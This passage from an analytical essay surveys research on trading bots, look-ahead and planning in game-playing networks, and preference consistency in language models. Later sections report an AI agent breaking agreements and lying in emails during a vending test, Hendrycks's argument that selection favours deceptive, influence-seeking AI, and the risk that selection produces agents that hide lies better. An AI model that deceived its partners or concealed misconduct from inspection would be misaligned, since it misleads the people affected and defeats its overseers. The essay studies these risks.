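Sandwich bots stayed in the market despite being fooled. Fortune (2022) reported that they had become so common by early 2022 that they were cutting into each other's profits, and they were still operating long after the $25 million loss. *Sandwiched and Silent* (2025) counted 2,932 sandwich attacks in November and December 2024 on orders that traders had sent through private channels, partly to avoid such bots. The attackers made $293,786, or about $100 per attack. *No Place to Hide* (2026) again found persistent sandwich bots attacking supposedly protected orders.

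A rough calculation suggests that this is because bait losses are small on average. The $2.76 million in known bait losses comes to about four cents for each of the 65.8 million transactions that Yang and colleagues searched. Adding the $25 million raises the average to about 42 cents. These figures leave out any attack that the search missed, and many bot transactions earn nothing, so they can't be compared directly with the $100. Even so, bait would have to be far more common, or far more costly, to make the strategy as a whole unprofitable. But an individual owner can lose years of profit to one trap.

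A few bots dominate the business. A single bot carried out nearly two-thirds of the private attacks of late 2024. *Towards Decentralized Searcher Competition in MEV Markets* (2026) studied bots that exploit price differences between trading venues and found that a small fraction of those using each strategy earned more than 60% of its profit. Wealth may be flowing to the best forecasters, as the market selection theorems describe, but privileged access to block assembly could also explain the concentration. According to *Measuring CEX-DEX Extracted Value and Searcher Profitability* (2025), three firms dominated Ethereum block assembly, and two of them ran their own trading bots.

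The most direct evidence on selection comes from Base, a faster and cheaper network connected to Ethereum. *To Wait or To Probe* (Wu and Öz, 2026) tracked 4,365 bots there that profit by trading a currency through several pools and back into itself. Some find a route in advance and send a finished trade. Others send many transactions, each of which searches the pools and trades only if it finds a profit. A middle group picks one route and checks it at the last moment. In July 2025 Base began ordering transactions in slices of 200 milliseconds instead of two seconds, which put slow, heavy transactions at a disadvantage. The table compares the four weeks before the change with the four weeks after it, but the success rates and costs cover the full nine months.

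| Type of bot | Average success rate | Cost per successful trade | Share of active bots before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finds its route in advance | 42.5% | 0.000095 ETH | 23% | 47% |
| Checks one route at the last moment | 18.5% | 0.000045 ETH | 13% | 28% |
| Searches many pools during the transaction | 4.6% | 0.000253 ETH | 63% | 25% |

The number of active bots fell from 983 to 462, and almost all of the loss was among those that searched during the transaction. Their numbers had begun to fall some weeks before the new rule, so the rule can't account for the whole decline. Their numbers also rose briefly in September 2025, when a wave of new tokens created routes that the other bots hadn't yet mapped.

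All three types trade on a calculated profit, so they competed on how they gathered information and did the calculation. Speed and fees determined which types did well, and deception played no part in Wu and Öz's explanation. The 37 searching bots that remained active after the change also cut their typical number of pool readings before a trade from 39 to 12.

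## What trained systems compute inside

Wu and Öz could sort bots by how they search for a trade because each type leaves a recognizable trace in its transactions, but a neural network's moves don't show how it chose them. A network that picks a chess move in one pass may be applying learned rules of thumb, or it may be comparing future moves internally, which would make it an explicit optimizer although nobody programmed it to search. To find out, researchers examine the network's *activations*, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, and change some of them to see what happens to the output.

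### Look-ahead in a chess network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) examined Leela's policy network without its search. The network keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares through 15 layers. They tested it on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved but a weaker network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight, a pawn captures it, and a rook then gives checkmate.

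"Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network" tested Leela Chess Zero on chess puzzles. For each puzzle, it made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that changed the network's preferred move. It then ran the network on the changed board and copied the activations for a single square into the network's run on the original board. If this changed the output, that square held information the network needed. Copying the square where the player's best move two turns ahead would land lowered the odds of the correct first move, on average, by enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The most influential unrelated square had less than a third of that effect. A simple decoder could also read the best move two turns ahead from the activations with 92% accuracy.

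Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, and they don't claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Their tests also trace only the best line of play, so they don't show whether the network compares that line with others, as an explicit optimizer would.

Even when the network finds the winning line, it may not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, recorded the move the same network would choose after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which a middle layer had the right move but the final output was wrong. The look-ahead worked normally in these puzzles, but the late layers shifted toward safer moves. Most of the lost solutions involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles the network played a quiet move instead. When the researchers adjusted the activations to counteract this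 shift, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles.

So this network contains both look-ahead and something like a rule in favor of safe play, and the rule sometimes overrides the look-ahead. As a result, the network misses checkmates in puzzles. The same caution might help against an opponent that sets traps, as it seems to have helped an early KataGo network against ring captures.

### Planning in Sokoban

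In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes through a maze onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied an agent that had learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in model of the game and no search procedure. They found plans in its activations, and changing a plan changed what the agent did. Its method resembled a search that works forward and backward at once, and it did better with extra computing time.

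The Sokoban result comes closer to explicit optimization than the chess result because the agent builds its plans step by step. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) cautions that each finding is specific to one task and a fixed look-ahead distance. Sokoban also has no opponent, so the agent never had to plan around someone trying to stop it.

### A world model is not yet a maximizer

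Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of its environment, however its developers built it. The theorem has these conditions:

- The environment has finitely many states, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
- The agent sees the full state and has at least two actions.
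- The probabilities that link actions to results never change.
- For every goal made of up to n steps, the agent succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would.

The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a stuck door opens on some unknown share of pushes. Someone offers the agent a choice of two goals, that the door opens at most 30 times in 100 pushes or that it opens more than 30 times, and sees which one the agent pursues. Raising the threshold until the agent switches reveals roughly how often the door opens. If P is the true probability of a result, the error of the extracted estimate is at most

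√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, this is about 0.075. With n = 10,001 it falls to 0.0075.

The agent is least reliable on rare events. At n = 101, an event with a probability of 0.001 has an error bound of 0.0047, so the agent's estimate could be zero or five times the true value. A deceiver would look for such events. KataGo misjudged rings of stones partly because they were rare in its training games.

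The theorem also has an exception for agents whose goals must all be met in the very next step. Such an agent needs no world model, and even if it is optimal, its choices may reveal nothing about the probabilities.

An agent can contain a model without calculating with it. Richens and colleagues say they prove that the model exists, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, the poker caller calls half of all bets. The equilibrium frequency is 2 / (2 + b), where b is the size of the bet, so anyone who knows that the rule is an equilibrium strategy can work out that b is $2. The caller follows this rule without comparing outcomes, even though the rule contains information about the bet size.

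An opponent who changes tactics also breaks the condition that probabilities stay fixed, and one who hides cards breaks the condition that the agent sees everything. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to less general agents and to agents that see only part of the environment, so it covers hidden cards better than changing tactics.

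### Strong performance from small rules

A chess network can play well without a tree search and still look ahead internally, as Leela's policy network does in some positions. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained on Stockfish's evaluations, which is no stronger than Leela's, also plays well without a tree search. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes that work as distilling a search-based algorithm into a network. The network's playing strength doesn't show whether it looks ahead internally, so it isn't enough to show that learned rules suffice.

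Arithmetic gives a clearer case of rules. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) finds that language models add using a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each respond to a simple numerical pattern, rather than by carrying digits from column to column as children learn to do. For 47 + 35, for example, some neurons might favor any answer between 80 and 90, and others any answer that ends in 2. Both groups would then support 82, even though neither adds the numbers.

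A language-model trader may write out an expected value before it buys, and rules like these may produce every figure in the calculation. The agent still compares outcomes in its written reasoning, so it can count as an explicit optimizer at that level. But it will make errors where the rules do, and a rival who knows which patterns trigger which rules could choose numbers that trigger the wrong ones.

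### Whether language models have a utility function

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They gave each outcome an average utility μ and a spread σ, and fitted these to the choices with

P(x over y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) )

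where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If both spreads are 1 and x has a utility 1 higher than y, the model should choose x about 76% of the time.

The fit improved as models grew. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a preference cycle like the apple-swapper's, compared with 25% for an agent choosing at random. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its outcomes. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time.

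This is mostly evidence that the models are as-if maximizers. Mazeika and colleagues also found that a simple decoder could predict the utilities from the models' activations, with more success in larger models. But as with the poker rule, information that a researcher can decode doesn't necessarily drive the model's choices.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they seem to want. They fitted utilities for seven models, and these predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then set writing and translation tasks as competitions and told the models that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their entry won. An agent that maximized its fitted utility would have worked harder for the outcomes it ranked highest. Judges preferred the work done for a high-utility outcome over the work done for a low-utility one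 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better, since work done under a direct instruction to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons.

Other researchers question whether a model has one utility function. If a model has a single ranking and its choices contain independent noise, then when it picks A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70% of the time. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, found that on nearly every task tested, seven open-weight models broke this rule too often for noise to explain. In one set of moral dilemmas, a model chose to sacrifice an athlete rather than an executive and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

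Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model behaves as if it held several consistent rankings and drew one for each answer. Three rankings are enough to make its overall preferences circular, as with the majority votes of Bales's three board members. A rival could then run a money pump by repeating each offer until the model accepts. A mixture of rankings often fitted the choices better than a single ranking, but one ranking was enough for Gemma 4 31B on three of the four tasks.

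The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Chawla and colleagues' test is stricter, because a model can break the 70% rule without forming a full cycle. They also used models of at most 35 billion parameters, while Mazeika and colleagues found the fewest cycles in the largest models.

Models' choices also depend on the surrounding wording. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) put the same questions to five models as part of different tasks, such as writing a news article or a Reddit post. The broad order of preferences held, but the rates at which models traded one good for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. A model that equated ten lives in one country with one life in another might equate 25 or 4 with one in a different task. In a related test on rankings of countries, the most capable of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also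 the most sensitive to the task. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) tested 82 models on two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem. The models chose the same option 4.3% of the time in one version and 68.8% in the other.

None of these tests included an opponent that lied, but they suggest that a rival may not need to lie. If a trading agent's preferences change with how a message is worded, whoever writes the message can steer the agent with true statements.

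### Whether errors grow less consistent on long tasks

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) studied models' mistakes instead of their preferences. They gave models the same task many times and split the error into squared bias and variance, the terms Gigerenzer and Brighton use for predictions. Bias is how far the average answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. *Error-incoherence* is the variance divided by the total error. If an asset is worth 10, a model that estimates 12 half the time and 14 the other half has a bias of 3 and a variance of 1, so its error-incoherence is 1/(9 + 1), or 1/10. A model that alternates between 7 and 13 is right on average, so all of its error is variance and its error-incoherence is 1.

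Hägele and colleagues found that error-incoherence rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took, across science questions, programming tasks and safety tests. Larger models made more consistent errors on easy questions and slightly less consistent ones on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small networks to imitate an optimizer step by step. As these networks grew, they learned the correct objective faster than they learned to pursue it consistently. Hägele and colleagues conclude that capable AI systems are less likely to fail by consistently pursuing a wrong goal and more likely to fail unpredictably.

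*Anthropic's “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, disputes the paper's conclusion, arguing that its measure of coherence reveals little about how well a model can pursue a goal. A model that is almost never wrong counts as highly incoherent if its few errors are random, while a broken model that gives the same wrong answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. In the comments, the research team agreed that "coherence" was a confusing name for the consistency of errors across attempts, but defended the result on task length as extremely robust. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* accepts the correlation but questions its cause. Longer reasoning may be able to justify more of a question's answer choices, in which case the pattern comes from the questions, not the models. The models also date from summer 2025, well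 before the current ones.

Inconsistent errors are somewhat harder for a rival to exploit than consistent ones, but they can still be exploited. A seller who asks 11.50 for the asset worth 10 would sell to the first model every time and to the second model half the time. When the second model doesn't buy, the seller loses nothing and can ask again.

A deceiver can also look for situations in which the model errs consistently. No one chose the questions in Hägele and colleagues' tests to mislead the models. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging a model's answers to the same question reduces variance without affecting bias, so averaging wouldn't help against a lie that works every time, like the false reports about executives.

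### Natural selection or domestication

These studies describe the systems training has produced so far. There is a separate dispute about what continued competition will produce. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks argues that AI systems meet the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: they differ, some spread more than others, and later systems inherit the features of successful ones. Selection usually favors selfish behavior and produces altruism only in special circumstances, so Hendrycks expects competition to favor AIs that increase their own influence, by deception if that works.

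In this argument, an AI can be selfish without having a selfish motive. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent AIs that happen to be harder to understand. The AI counts as selfish because it reduces human control, regardless of what it computes internally.

In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet Lewontin's conditions, but they regard these as a bare minimum. In nature, variation is mostly small and blind, and features pass from parents to offspring, whereas AI engineers can partly foresee the effects of a change, redesign a system from scratch, and copy ideas from unrelated systems. Boudry and Friederich compare this to domestication. When breeders select animals for docility, competition to be chosen makes the animals tamer. A harsh market could likewise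 favor obedient AI if customers want it. They do agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AIs dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human supervision.

How closely AI development resembles domestication depends partly on how well people can inspect the systems they choose, because breeders can select only for traits they can observe. In Andon Labs' vending test, Claude Opus 5 made the most money and broke the most agreements. An owner who looked only at the final balance would choose it, but might not after reading its emails. If owners reject every agent they catch lying, they may favor agents that hide their lies better, as in McNally and Jackson's model of concealed cheating.

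### What reinforcement learning strengthens

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning doesn't by default produce agents that aim to maximize reward. In a basic version of the method, each action changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

where R is the reward, α sets the size of the step, and the last term is the direction that makes action a more likely in situation s. The reward determines how strongly the network changes. Nothing in the formula requires the network to represent the reward or to want it.

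Suppose a trading agent buys just before a price rise and earns a reward. The training update strengthens whatever led it to buy, which might be a forecast of the profit or a habit of buying when bids outnumber asks. If both would lead the agent to buy, training can strengthen both, and it distinguishes between them only in situations where they lead to different actions. Such situations are rare in a fixed market and more common in a changing one, which fits Robalino and Robson's result that a steady supply of new games favors players who model their opponents.

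The argument allows for maximizers. If an agent that forecasts its reward arises during training and gets more reward than agents that follow habits, training will strengthen the forecasting. Sokoban may be an example, because planning helps in a game where each puzzle is new and a mistake can be permanent. But the plans in Sokoban concern where the boxes go, and the agent needn't represent the reward itself.

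### Predictions about competing agents

Hendrycks's argument implies that agents will act to preserve and spread themselves, and Boudry and Friederich's implies that agents will have whatever traits their owners select. Neither argument covers whether such agents calculate expected values or follow rules. Extrapolating from Mazeika and colleagues' results suggests that agents will increasingly resemble expected-utility maximizers. In Turner's view, agents would have a mixture of goals and habits left over from the situations that training rewarded. Hägele and colleagues expect agents' failures on long tasks to be inconsistent.

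To mislead a maximizer, a liar has to change an estimate that affects its choice, but a liar facing a collection of habits only has to find the right cue. Urgency may have been such a cue in the false-news experiments, where one report worked only when its tone was urgent, even though urgency is poor evidence that a claim is true. However, the test was small and covered only one stock.

The systems researchers have examined most closely had little practice against deceivers. Leela learned by playing copies of itself, which could set traps but couldn't hide pieces. The Sokoban agent had no opponent, and Ruoss and colleagues' network learned to imitate Stockfish's judgments. Language models learn from text that contains plenty of lies, and developers train them to refuse some manipulative requests, but the tests of their arithmetic and preferences included no adversary. The Generals.io network,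 however, learned against copies of itself that could feint and move armies out of sight. Straka and colleagues found what may be its estimate of where the hidden enemy base is. They didn't alter that estimate to see whether the network's moves would change, which is the kind of test that revealed look-ahead in Leela.
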